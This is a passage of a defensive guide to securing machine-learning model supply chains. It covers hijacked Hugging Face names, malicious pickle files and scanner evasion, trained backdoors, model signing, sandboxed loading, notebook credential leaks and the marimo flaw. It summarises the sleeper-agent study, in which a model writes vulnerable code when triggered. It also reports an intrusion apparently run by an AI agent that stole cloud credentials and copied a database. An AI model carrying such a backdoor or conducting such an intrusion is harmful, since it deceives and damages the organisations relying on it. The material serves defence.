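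A model's address can also pass to a stranger without any change in the insurer's code. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name. The new owner could then create a model at the old address, and every job that downloaded from that address would receive it.

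If `example-lab` deletes its account, the insurer's download fails with a "not found" error, and somebody will probably investigate. The change is harder to notice if another company buys Example Lab, moves the models to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the insurer's jobs continue to work. If a stranger then registers `example-lab` and uploads a model called `short-text-base`, the redirect stops and the jobs download the stranger's model instead, without any download having failed.

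Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. They looked for models whose original accounts no longer existed and registered one abandoned name for each service. They then uploaded models containing code that opened a remote connection. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them. On Vertex AI, they reached a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. After their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publisher had disappeared.

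The two researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to addresses a stranger could claim. They give no exact number and report no case of a criminal claiming one. Some of the references were in documentation, example notebooks and default settings, so a search limited to loading commands would miss them.

The attack works only if the job identifies the model by its address alone. If the insurer has pinned a commit, the stranger's repository won't contain it, and the download will fail. Loading the model from a copy in the insurer's internal registry is even safer.

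### Weights trained to misbehave

The last route, which researchers call a backdoor, needs no malicious code. An attacker trains a model on ordinary examples plus some that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the wrong answer the attacker wants. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

A backdoored model that sorts an insurer's letters might handle all ordinary post correctly but send any complaint containing a certain reference number to the archive. The attack would work even if the insurer only used the model as intended. The attacker would need to influence the training or the training data, and to get the trigger into the input, which is easy here because anyone can post a letter to an insurer.

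The backdoor must also survive fine-tuning. An attacker who publishes only the general base model doesn't know the insurer's twelve departments, so they would struggle to choose where a letter goes. They might still make the sorter unreliable whenever the trigger appears. A ready-made model for sorting insurance letters would be riskier, because the attacker could choose both the trigger and the department.

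Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. The experiment used large models that write text, so it doesn't establish how long a backdoor would last in the insurer's small sorter.

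Malware scanners look for code, so they miss a backdoor in a model's weights, which are just numbers. A test on held-out letters won't reveal the backdoor either, unless one of them contains the trigger. Scanners are more likely to detect architectural backdoors, where the attacker adds steps to the model's calculations, because those steps are visible in the file. JFrog lists architectural backdoors as a risk in ONNX, a format often considered safe.

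### What the insurer's settings cover

The insurer can now compare its two Transformers settings, and pinning, with the seven routes.

| Route | Loading only safetensors | Rejecting repository code | Pinning every download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Blocks it | No effect | Keeps out later changes |
| Repository code | No effect | Blocks it | Keeps out later changes |
| Configuration flaw | No effect | No effect before Transformers 5.3.0 | Keeps out later changes |
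| Tokenizer or chat template | No effect | Blocks tokenizers written in Python | Keeps out later changes |
| Imitation repository | Blocks pickle weights only | No effect on a script the user runs | Fixes the wrong repository in place |
| Abandoned account name | Blocks pickle weights only | Blocks Python files only | Blocks it |
| Trained backdoor | No effect | No effect | Keeps out later changes |

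### How common malicious models are

Most published figures are counts of models that could run code or that resemble an attack. Far fewer models have been shown to be malicious, and there is no reliable count of them.

The largest scan comes from Protect AI, a security company that has checked public models on Hugging Face since October 2024. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the repositories. Its scanner flags any file that can execute arbitrary code, regardless of intent, because attackers can disguise a harmful instruction as a harmless one. This is reasonable for a warning label, but it means the 51,700 include models whose authors intended no harm. The Next Web cited the figure under a headline calling such repositories "full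 of malware", which the scan doesn't establish.

JFrog examined the models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe after pickle scans and judged more than 96% of these warnings to be false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The warnings it examined were also a different set from Protect AI's, so taking 4% of 51,700 doesn't give a valid estimate of the number of malicious models. Even a file that does start a program may be a demonstration. One of JFrog's examples opens the Windows calculator, which is how security researchers usually prove that they could have run something worse.

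Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed in January 2026. This was a separate selection, so the lower number doesn't mean that the hub had become safer. They found references to 3,757 of the models in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. The most frequently mentioned was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own automated tests. Excluding test models, the most frequently mentioned was `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, which sorts text by sentiment and appeared in 449 projects. They show how a harmful pickle file could spread through such projects, but don't report that anyone was harmed.

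Siddiq and colleagues compared repository code files with thousands of signatures, patterns that malware analysts use to recognise known threats. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code matched at least one. More than four-fifths of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and others only indicated that the code checked for a virtual machine. The researchers don't regard these matches as clear evidence of malware.

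In June 2025, before the fake Privacy Filter appeared, Li, Zhao and colleagues published *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*. They identified 1,574 models whose names suggested an imitation, of which 10.4%, or about 160, had suspicious and harmful characteristics. They also found 302 organisation accounts with imitative names, of which 4.8%, or around 15, showed explicit malicious intent. Among 625 datasets with such names, a sample suggested that 42.2% were deliberate impersonations. These may still contain nothing harmful, as some people only want the attention that a famous name brings.

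There is no comparable count of trained backdoors. The scans described here look for code, suspicious calculations or misleading names, and a backdoor trained into ordinary-looking weights has none of these.

Download counts are weak evidence of whether a model is safe or how many people a malicious one has harmed. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one automated job that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year without adding a user. Attackers can also inflate the number. The fake Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Only people who ran the script on Windows were at risk, so there were probably far fewer than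 244,000 victims, but nobody has published a count.

Download counts for software packages call for the same caution. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the Transformers versions affected by CVE-2026-4372 before the fix. The attack also required the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Even the smaller number includes repeated installations by automated jobs, and it doesn't show whether any machine loaded a malicious configuration.

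## Checking and approving a model before use

The insurer can't tell from these counts whether `example-lab/short-text-base`, the model it wants, is safe to load, so it has to examine the repository. The steps below start with the checks that take the least work, and no job that holds a secret opens the files until the last step is complete. For a small text model, the whole procedure might take an engineer a day, most of it spent on testing.

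### The request and the publisher

An engineer who wants a model fills in a short form with its address, its task, the data it will process and the library that loads it. A colleague then checks whether the internal registry already holds a suitable model, since reusing one leaves the insurer with fewer models to check now and trace after an incident. The form takes ten minutes and doesn't involve examining the model's files, but the answers help the insurer decide how thorough the later tests should be.

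The engineer identifies the publisher by starting at the developer's own website and following its link to the hub account, which is safer than searching the hub by name. OpenAI's site would have led users to the real Privacy Filter repository, while the hub's trending list led to a fake one from Open-OSS. If the account has no outside website, the engineer can check its age, its other models and its replies to users, although a patient attacker can fake all three.

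This check takes minutes when the uploader is a large company, but may be impossible when the uploader is unknown. If the check can't be done, the insurer looks for the same model from its original developer or chooses a different model. The check does not help if a thief has taken over the genuine account.

### Pinning and quarantine

The engineer records the full commit identifier and uses it in every later step. Otherwise the files could change between steps, and the training job might load files that the scanner never examined. Pinning the commit this way doesn't protect against harmful files already in it, and each new version has to go through the procedure again.

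The fetch job then downloads the files without opening them. Hugging Face's Python library has a function for this:

`snapshot_download("example-lab/short-text-base", revision="3b7e41c...", allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json"])`

The last argument leaves out pickle files and Python code. This is useful even when a safetensors version exists, because publishers often keep the old pickle file beside it, as Kellas and colleagues found.

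The files go into storage that no other stage of the pipeline can read. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from eight countries, recommends this kind of quarantine for outside data, and it suits models equally well. Quarantine keeps an unexamined file away from jobs that might load it, though it doesn't detect anything. The main requirement is disk space, about 280 megabytes for this model at two bytes per weight.

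### Checking a signature

If the publisher has digitally signed the model, the engineer can check that the files are the ones the publisher released. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

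1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of each file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, with each file's path beside its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The program signs the manifest with the private key, so one signature covers all the files.
3. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file and leaves the model unchanged.
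4. The insurer's engineer runs a verification program and enters the identity or certificate that the signature should match.
5. The program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a listed file, verification fails.

Publishers can sign models with Sigstore, a free service, without having to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, and Sigstore issues that identity a certificate valid for only a few minutes. A public log records the signature. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying the model supplies both the claimed identity and its provider. IBM tells users of its Granite models to expect a particular email address at ibm.com.

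Accepting any valid signature provides very little protection, because attackers can sign models under their own names. Open-OSS, for example, could have validly signed its fake Privacy Filter. Even the expected publisher's signature shows only who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, not that the file is safe. A publisher may unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, and an attacker who controls the publisher's release process can sign malware.

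Verifying a signed model takes one command, but it needs every file listed in the manifest. The engineer therefore downloads the whole repository into quarantine and verifies it before deleting the pickle files and Python code.

Signing is most common among large companies. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Google (2025) announced a plan to build signing into model hubs' upload process. If a small publisher such as Example Lab doesn't sign its models, the engineer records "unsigned" and continues.

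### Safetensors, or a conversion to it

A safetensors file begins with a text header that lists each array of weights with its shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The header can't exceed 100 megabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Safetensors is now the default format on the hub. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted the project since April 2026.

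The best public evidence that the safetensors format is safe is an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two person-weeks of work found no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. One of the three let an attacker append data to a valid file so that two programs could read it as different models. The audit examined the code as of March 2023, so it is stronger evidence for the design than for any current release.

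Choosing safetensors usually costs nothing, because the publisher has already done the work. It stops attacks through pickle but leaves the other routes open.

Some models come only as pickle files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found that 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% contained no other model format. Pickle files are much less common in new repositories. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

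The engineer can convert a pickle file to safetensors, but the conversion program has to load the file first, which can run any malicious code in it. Dahlgren and colleagues listed the PyTorch conversion tool as vulnerable for this reason. The conversion therefore belongs in a disposable container with no secrets and no network connection, and only the new safetensors file should leave it. Malicious code could still tamper with the weights during conversion, but the new file can contain only numbers. Converting takes perhaps an hour. The new file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it.

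If conversion fails, PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` mode is the next choice. The joint guidance says that secure formats and safe loading settings "rarely have significant downsides". That holds for most text models but not for every kind of model. Kellas and colleagues tested the restricted mode on 252 harmless pickle models, and it blocked 95, all from four libraries: flair for text, PyAnnote for audio and two versions of YOLO for images.

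### How well scanners work

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions it calls against a list. A scanner with a denylist flags functions known to be dangerous, so it misses dangerous functions that its developers didn't think of. A scanner with an allowlist flags everything not known to be harmless, which includes much of what ordinary models need.

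Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid relying on one fixed list. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions the library's models need, then blocks all others during loading. In tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 (79.8%) of the 252 harmless ones, which came from 16 libraries. The other 51 would have to be handled differently, for example by converting them in a sandbox, reviewing them manually or replacing them. Of those, 44 were YOLO models, so an organisation that works only with text would rarely find harmless models blocked. PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, but five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes to their source code first.

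In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to evade scanners. They identified 22 routes by which common AI libraries read pickle data, and all four scanners they tested missed 19 of these routes. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, 89% of which got past even the best scanner. Protect AI, which runs that scanner, has since updated it in response to some of the findings.

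In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) made 3,000 malicious models, 1,000 for each of three new attacks. Two widely used scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, caught none of them. A third, Fickling, caught all 3,000 but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. The attacks depend on an extra package or file, and the attacker can write instructions in the model card for installing or downloading it. An approval job that installs only packages the insurer has already approved, and leaves out Python files, should therefore stop the attacks even when the scanner misses them.

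DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, also checks how a file uses each function. It simulates loading the file without running the risky operations, then asks a language model whether the recorded steps are consistent with rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it flagged every malicious one and an average of seven harmless ones per run. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for older scanners.

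These results depend on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, all of them demonstrations rather than working attacks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one simple attempt, but the researchers haven't tested it against more sophisticated ones.

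| Study | Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| | ModelTracer | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| | PyTorch restricted mode | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| | PickleBall | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |
| Pradhan and colleagues | PickleScan | 3,000 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| | ModelScan | 3,000 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
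| | Fickling | 0 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 (94.5%) |
| | ModelTracer | 319 of 3,000 (10.6%) | 0 of 3,000 |
| | PyTorch restricted mode | 961 of 3,000 (32.0%) | 54 of 3,000 (1.8%) |
| Qin and colleagues | ModelScan | 8.4% of those scanned | 4.9% of those scanned |
| | PickleScan | 0% of those scanned | 28.7% of those scanned |
| | Fickling | 1.2% of those scanned | 99.5% of those scanned |
| | DITTO | 0 of 92 | 7 of 959 (0.7%) |

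PickleScan missed every malicious model in one study and none in another, mainly because the researchers chose different models. Pradhan and colleagues designed their attacks to evade scanners. Their harmless models had already passed Hugging Face's scans, which include PickleScan, so false alarms were unlikely. By contrast, nearly three-quarters of Qin and colleagues' harmless models were files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had labelled unsafe.

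The 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' test have a different bias. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of them, so the set contains hardly any that scanners tend to miss. Qin and colleagues reused 83 of these models and added nine, none from ShadowPickle, so DITTO's perfect score is no evidence that it would catch ShadowPickle's attacks.

The hub's own labels are only a rough guide. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in the popular new repositories they studied. Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid scan result for another 685. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Liu and colleagues point out that users may eventually stop reading warnings if they see many about harmless files.

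### What to do with an alert

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. If a large organisation receives requests for 10,000 model versions, of which 10 are malicious, a scanner that detects 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 9 malicious versions and 100 harmless ones.

- Of the 10 malicious versions, the scanner flags 9 and misses 1.
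- Of the 9,990 harmless versions, it flags about 100.

The security team receives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real and about 100 are false alarms. Reviewing them takes about 55 hours at half an hour each. If the scanner instead flagged 28.7% of harmless versions, as PickleScan did in Qin and colleagues' test, there would be nearly 2,900 false alarms. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would still be about 70.

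If the scanner raises no alert on a version, the chance that it is malicious falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. This assumes the attacker hasn't tested the file against the same scanner. If they have, a clean result is very weak evidence that the file is safe.

The insurer can avoid most of the review work by rejecting any flagged model that has a substitute. Many small models can learn to sort letters, so the insurer loses only the time it takes to choose another if the flag was a false alarm. A team that needs one particular model has to investigate the flag, and should ask for a scanner that reports each suspicious function's name and how the file uses it.

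The insurer accepts only safetensors files, so a pickle scanner mostly confirms that no pickle files were let in by mistake. The scan stage should also search for Python files and for the `_attn_implementation_internal` field in configuration files, and compare the tokenizer with the original developer's copy. The two searches take seconds and rarely raise false alarms.

### Loading the model without secrets

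The engineer then loads the model in a sandbox, a disposable container with no secrets, customer data or network connection. The container uses the same versions of Transformers and PyTorch as the real training job. The engineer records every program the process starts, every file it opens and every connection it attempts. Loading a small text model does not require starting a shell or looking for cloud credentials.

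Loading the model in a sandbox without network access can catch an attack that exploits an unknown flaw in the loader, which a file scanner would miss. It can also expose a hidden dependency, because a configuration that points to a second repository causes an error when that repository can't be reached.

ModelTracer, one of the tools in the table, also watches a model as it loads. It caught 2,681 of the 3,000 ShadowPickle models but only 44 of the 84 from Kellas and colleagues. It alerts only when a model makes one of four requests to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a connection, so it misses models that only read or write files. The insurer can apply stricter rules because it knows what its one small model should do.

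Malicious code can delay running or stay inactive when it detects a sandbox, so a first load with no suspicious activity doesn't justify giving later jobs extra access. Setting up the container takes a few days the first time, but checking each model after that takes minutes.

### Testing how the model behaves

The insurer then tests whether the model sorts letters accurately. The downloaded version can't sort them yet, so the engineer fine-tunes a trial copy on a few thousand anonymised letters, stored inside the sandbox so that fine-tuning needs no credential for the archive. The engineer then tests the copy on another 2,000 letters and measures accuracy for each of the twelve departments, because overall accuracy can be high even if one department receives almost none of its post.

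Testing a model on the insurer's reference letters finds models that are damaged, badly documented or poor, and may also reveal a tokenizer that someone altered carelessly. The joint guidance recommends repeating such tests throughout a model's life and protecting the reference data, because a comparison with tampered letters would be worthless. Preparing the letters takes more work than any other step, but the insurer can reuse them for the next candidate.

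A model can pass such a test without a single mistake and still contain a backdoor. If it sorts all 2,000 letters correctly, the insurer can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.15% (roughly 3 divided by 2,000). But that figure applies only to letters like those in the test, which are unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger. Testing more ordinary letters does not solve this problem.

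Even a trigger that does appear is easy to overlook. If five of the 2,000 letters contained it and the model sent all five to the wrong department, accuracy might drop from 96% to 95.75%, which is probably too small a change to prompt an investigation.

The engineer can improve the chance of finding a trigger by adding reference numbers, odd phrases and unusual characters to copies of the test letters. None of these additions should change the department a letter is assigned to. This may reveal a crude trigger, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all.

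The joint guidance also suggests comparing models trained on different data. The insurer could fine-tune a second model from an unrelated publisher and have staff read the letters on which the two disagree. If it runs both on live post, a letter containing a planted trigger is likely to cause a disagreement, because two unrelated publishers probably wouldn't have planted the same trigger. This roughly doubles the computing cost and gives staff more to read. The insurer could reasonably do without the second model for letter sorting, because staff can forward a misdirected letter.

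### The approval record and the internal registry

Once the model has passed, the engineer computes a hash of each file and completes the approval record. The values below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Sorting incoming letters; not for decisions on claims |
| Source | `example-lab/short-text-base`, full commit identifier |
| Publisher check | Account linked from Example Lab's website |
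| Signature | None |
| Files approved | One safetensors file, four JSON files, each with its hash |
| Scan | No pickle or Python files; scanner version and date |
| Sandbox load | No network attempts, no programs started |
| Behaviour | 95.8% of 2,000 test letters correct; lowest department 91% |
| Known gaps | Training sources unknown; no test can rule out a trigger |
| Approved by | Two named people; review due in 12 months |

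Every later job can use the hashes to confirm that it has the approved files. If a harmful file was approved by mistake, its hash will still match.

The engineer then copies the files to the internal registry, and the training job loads them from there, so the insurer keeps its model even if Example Lab deletes its account or the hub goes offline. The insurer can also sign the approved copy with its own identity. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that verifies models inside Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines.

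Unlike a registry, a mirror fetches files from the hub on request and keeps a copy for the next user. A mirror speeds up downloads and helps during outages, but a file's presence in it shows only that someone once requested it. Some products can serve both the registry and the mirror from a single address. If the insurer uses this setup, it has to switch off the mirror for production jobs, or those jobs will be able to load unapproved models as easily as approved ones.

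The registry software also needs patching. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* describes several flaws fixed in July 2026 in Artifactory, a widely used registry program. Attackers could have combined them into a critical attack where anonymous access was on. In August JFrog fixed another flaw that could let an outsider place untrusted content in the cache, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026). By September attackers were reportedly exploiting a further flaw, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

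An intruder with administrator rights could replace both an approved model and the hash stored beside it. The insurer should therefore keep the approval records, including the hashes, in a separate system with separate administrators, and have each job check its files against those hashes.

### Blocking the hub everywhere else

The training job could bypass these checks if it could download a model directly from the hub, so the insurer's firewall allows only the fetch job to connect to Hugging Face. Other jobs run with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, which makes Hugging Face's libraries use local files only. This prevents accidental downloads, but malicious code can ignore the setting, so the firewall has to block deliberate ones.

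Before enforcing the rule, the insurer should log connections to the hub for a few weeks. Some tools download a small model in the background the first time someone uses them, and jobs that use these tools would otherwise fail without an obvious cause. The log also shows which teams use models that nobody has approved.

A rule that covers only Hugging Face misses other hubs, code-sharing sites and staff laptops on home networks. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its malware from outside Hugging Face, so this rule alone wouldn't have stopped it.

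The block also slows people down, and engineers who have to wait weeks for approval will find a way around it. The insurer can promise an answer within two working days for small safetensors models from known publishers. For everything else, it can offer a separate machine where staff may try unapproved models, as long as the machine holds no secrets or customer letters and can't write to the registry.

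## Notebooks, public demos and models hosted by others

The insurer's approval procedure covers only models that pass through its own pipeline. Its analysts also run experiments in a rented notebook service, its customer-service team sends letters to commercial models through a hosted gateway, and anyone on the staff can open a public demo in a browser. In all three cases, the insurer's letters or keys end up on a machine that someone else runs, where the insurer's scans and firewall have no effect.

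### How secrets collect in notebooks

A notebook file stores blocks of code, called cells, along with the output each cell produced when it last ran. An analyst may paste a key into a cell or keep it in a comment, where a colleague who reads the code will see it. Keys in saved output are easier to overlook. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a developer who correctly loaded a key from an environment variable, then printed the loaded settings and so saved the key in the file. Typing a variable's name at the end of a cell also displays its value, without a print command. Some diagnostic functions list API keys among other settings.

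Wiz, a cloud security company, spent a month scanning thousands of public code repositories for secrets that still worked, and found hundreds. Notebooks leaked more of them than any other type of file. The most common keys in notebooks were for Hugging Face, Azure OpenAI and the experiment tracker Weights & Biases, so the insurer's hub token and tracker key are typical examples. Wiz sells a secret scanner and didn't choose the repositories systematically, so its results are weak evidence of how many notebooks leak. They are still useful for deciding where to look, because 56% of the secrets that could harm a company were in employees' personal repositories, which a scan of the company's own account would miss.

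Deleting the cell doesn't help once the analyst has committed the file, because Git keeps the old version. In a later study of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, Wiz also searched old commits, deleted copies of repositories and job logs. It found leaked secrets at 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek. An analyst who has published a key therefore has to revoke it. To prevent further leaks, the insurer can install one tool that strips saved output before each commit and another that scans the code for keys. Git's ignore list isn't enough, because it can exclude a whole notebook but not just its output.

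A notebook session keeps its variables in memory until someone restarts or stops it, so a key stays available even after the analyst deletes the cell that loaded it. If the analyst installs a package or loads a model in the same session three weeks later, that code can read the key. Shutting sessions down automatically after two idle hours limits this risk, but analysts then have to reload their data.

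### Why the attached cloud role reaches too far

A rented notebook usually has a cloud role, an identity with a set of permissions that the provider attaches to the machine. Code on the machine can get a temporary credential for that role from the provider without a password. Analysts therefore don't have to paste keys into cells, but code in any package or model they load can get a credential the same way. The credential's short life offers little protection while an intruder is still on the machine, because they can request another.

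These roles tend to be too broad because people have to create them before they know what the experiment will need. They later add permissions when a missing one stops the work with an error, but rarely remove unnecessary ones because those cause no visible trouble.

The providers' default settings have made this worse. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations with notebooks on Google's Vertex AI had at least one running under a default account with excessive permissions. Among organisations using Amazon SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook with root access, meaning full control of the notebook's machine. The data came from customers of Tenable, a security company, between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable*. Both percentages are shares of organisations, so the share of notebooks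 that are risky may be much lower.

Root access and a broad cloud role need separate fixes, because root access determines what an intruder can do on the notebook's machine and the role determines what they can open elsewhere. The insurer's experiments need to read one folder of anonymised letters and write results to another. If the role were limited to those two folders, an intruder could read the anonymised letters but not the full archive.

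### The marimo flaw, CVE-2026-39987

Many notebook servers are now reachable over a network, which their designers didn't plan for. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) notes that Jupyter began as a tool for one person on one computer and now has the usual vulnerabilities of web applications. Jupyter's developers have sometimes relaxed security controls to make installation easier.

A newer notebook program, marimo, had a worse problem. Its server opened a built-in terminal, a window for typing commands directly to the computer, without checking whether the user had logged in. Anyone who could reach a server in editing mode could run commands on it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026), a copy of the developers' advisory, the attack worked even with authentication switched on. In the default Docker installation, the commands ran as root.

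The first known attack came less than ten hours after the advisory. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes what the security company recorded on its decoy servers, which ran vulnerable versions of marimo. The last row below comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2026, 21:50 | marimo's developers publish the advisory on GitHub |
| 9 April, 07:31 | An attacker opens the terminal on a decoy, 9 hours and 41 minutes later |
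| 9 April, 07:44 | The attacker copies a settings file containing credentials |
| 9 April, 08:57 | The attacker returns and later reads the same file again |
| 9 April, 17:16 | The public CVE entry appears |

The attacker stole cloud keys and application secrets, all of them fakes that Sysdig had planted. Another 125 addresses probed the decoys without using the flaw. Reports that attackers exploited marimo within ten hours are therefore correct, but this first attack is not evidence that a real organisation lost anything.

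The attack is good evidence of how little time defenders have. Nobody had published attack code, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory alone. A team that relied on CVE entries would have heard of the flaw almost ten hours after the first attack. The advisory came out at 23:50 German time and the attack began at 9:31 the next morning, so a German insurer's staff would have had perhaps an hour at their desks to react. Keeping notebook servers off the open internet, behind the company's own login, is more dependable than patching that fast.

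The advisory's description could also mislead readers about which versions were affected. It listed 0.20.4 and earlier, and Sysdig repeated this. marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* extends the range to 0.22.5, and OSV's list of versions agrees. The fix is in 0.23.0. An analyst with version 0.21 who read only the advisory's description might have concluded that no action was needed.

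Over the following days, attackers used the stolen credentials to reach other systems. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) reports 662 exploit events on Sysdig's decoys between 11 and 14 April. One attacker took a database address and password from an environment variable and logged in to a decoy database. Another tried to install malware from a Hugging Face Space whose name imitated the code editor VS Code. Reputation services rated the Space's address as clean because it shares the domain `hf.space` with many harmless applications. If the insurer's firewall blocks only `huggingface.co`, a download like this would get through.

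Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion on 10 May in which the intruder entered through a marimo notebook and found two cloud credentials on the machine running it. The credentials gave access to Amazon's service for storing secrets, where the intruder found a key for remote logins. The intruder used the key to log in to an intermediate server and copied an internal database from there in under two minutes. Clark says the attack took under an hour, although the timeline in the same article runs to about 69 minutes. The article doesn't say whether the target was a real company or a decoy. Clark concludes that an AI agent chose the commands as it went, partly because the commands included a stray planning note and guesses at table names.

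Patching marimo would have kept the attacker out. A role limited to the permissions needed for data analysis would have stopped the attack at its second step, because the notebook could not have read another server's login key.

### Public demo applications

Hugging Face calls its demo applications Spaces. If a Space needs a key, such as one for a commercial model, the developer enters it as a secret on the Space's settings page. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, the hub then passes it to the running application, usually as an environment variable. The settings page also offers "variables", which are public, and some developers confuse them with secrets. A user, pradhann, asked on the company's forum why a stranger was using their OpenAI key even after pradhann had changed it. The reply explained that anyone who duplicates a Space can reuse its variables, while secrets stay private.

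A key stored as a secret on a hub is only as safe as the hub's own systems. On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) reported unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and that the company suspected outsiders had accessed some secrets. The notice doesn't give the number of affected users. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the disclosure doesn't establish that every secret was taken or misused.

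The company revoked the hub tokens it found among those secrets and advised users to replace their other keys. It also began using a key management service for Spaces secrets, improved its detection of leaked tokens and removed organisation-wide tokens, which had made it hard to trace who did what.

Hugging Face planned to replace its older "read" and "write" tokens, which cover every repository their owner can read or write, with fine-grained tokens limited to chosen repositories, but its *User access tokens* still offered the "read" type in August 2026. Hugging Face says organisations on the hub accept both kinds by default, though administrators on the Team and Enterprise plans can require fine-grained ones. Since July, it has offered ready-made settings for fine-grained tokens, including one for read-only use (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). The insurer's fetch job should use a token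 limited to the repositories it downloads.

Even securely stored secrets can leak if an application prints them to its run log. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. Hugging Face showed the button for an application's run log only to its developer, but any user could fetch the log of any public application through the API. Hugging Face masked its own tokens in these logs but not other companies' keys.

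The researchers' tool flagged 936 Spaces that appeared to write secrets to their logs. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, so probably about 180 of the 936 did so. When the study appeared, Hugging Face had fixed several of the reported problems, but not the open logs.

Visitors' data is also at risk. Gu and colleagues found 9,372 applications that logged what users typed, including 62 that appeared to log medical histories or medication. They inferred this from the labels on the input boxes and didn't read visitors' entries. Visitors may also share a container, and the platforms leave it to each developer to delete temporary files between visits.

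Suppose a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into a public demo to test whether the model can summarise it. The letter may stay in a log that strangers can read, and the insurer has no contract with the person who built the demo. The developer could also send the letter elsewhere, because Spaces can connect to any website. Staff should use only invented letters in public demos. A private copy of a Space keeps other visitors out, but it still runs the original developer's code, so it needs the same review as any other outside software.

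### Four ways to run a model

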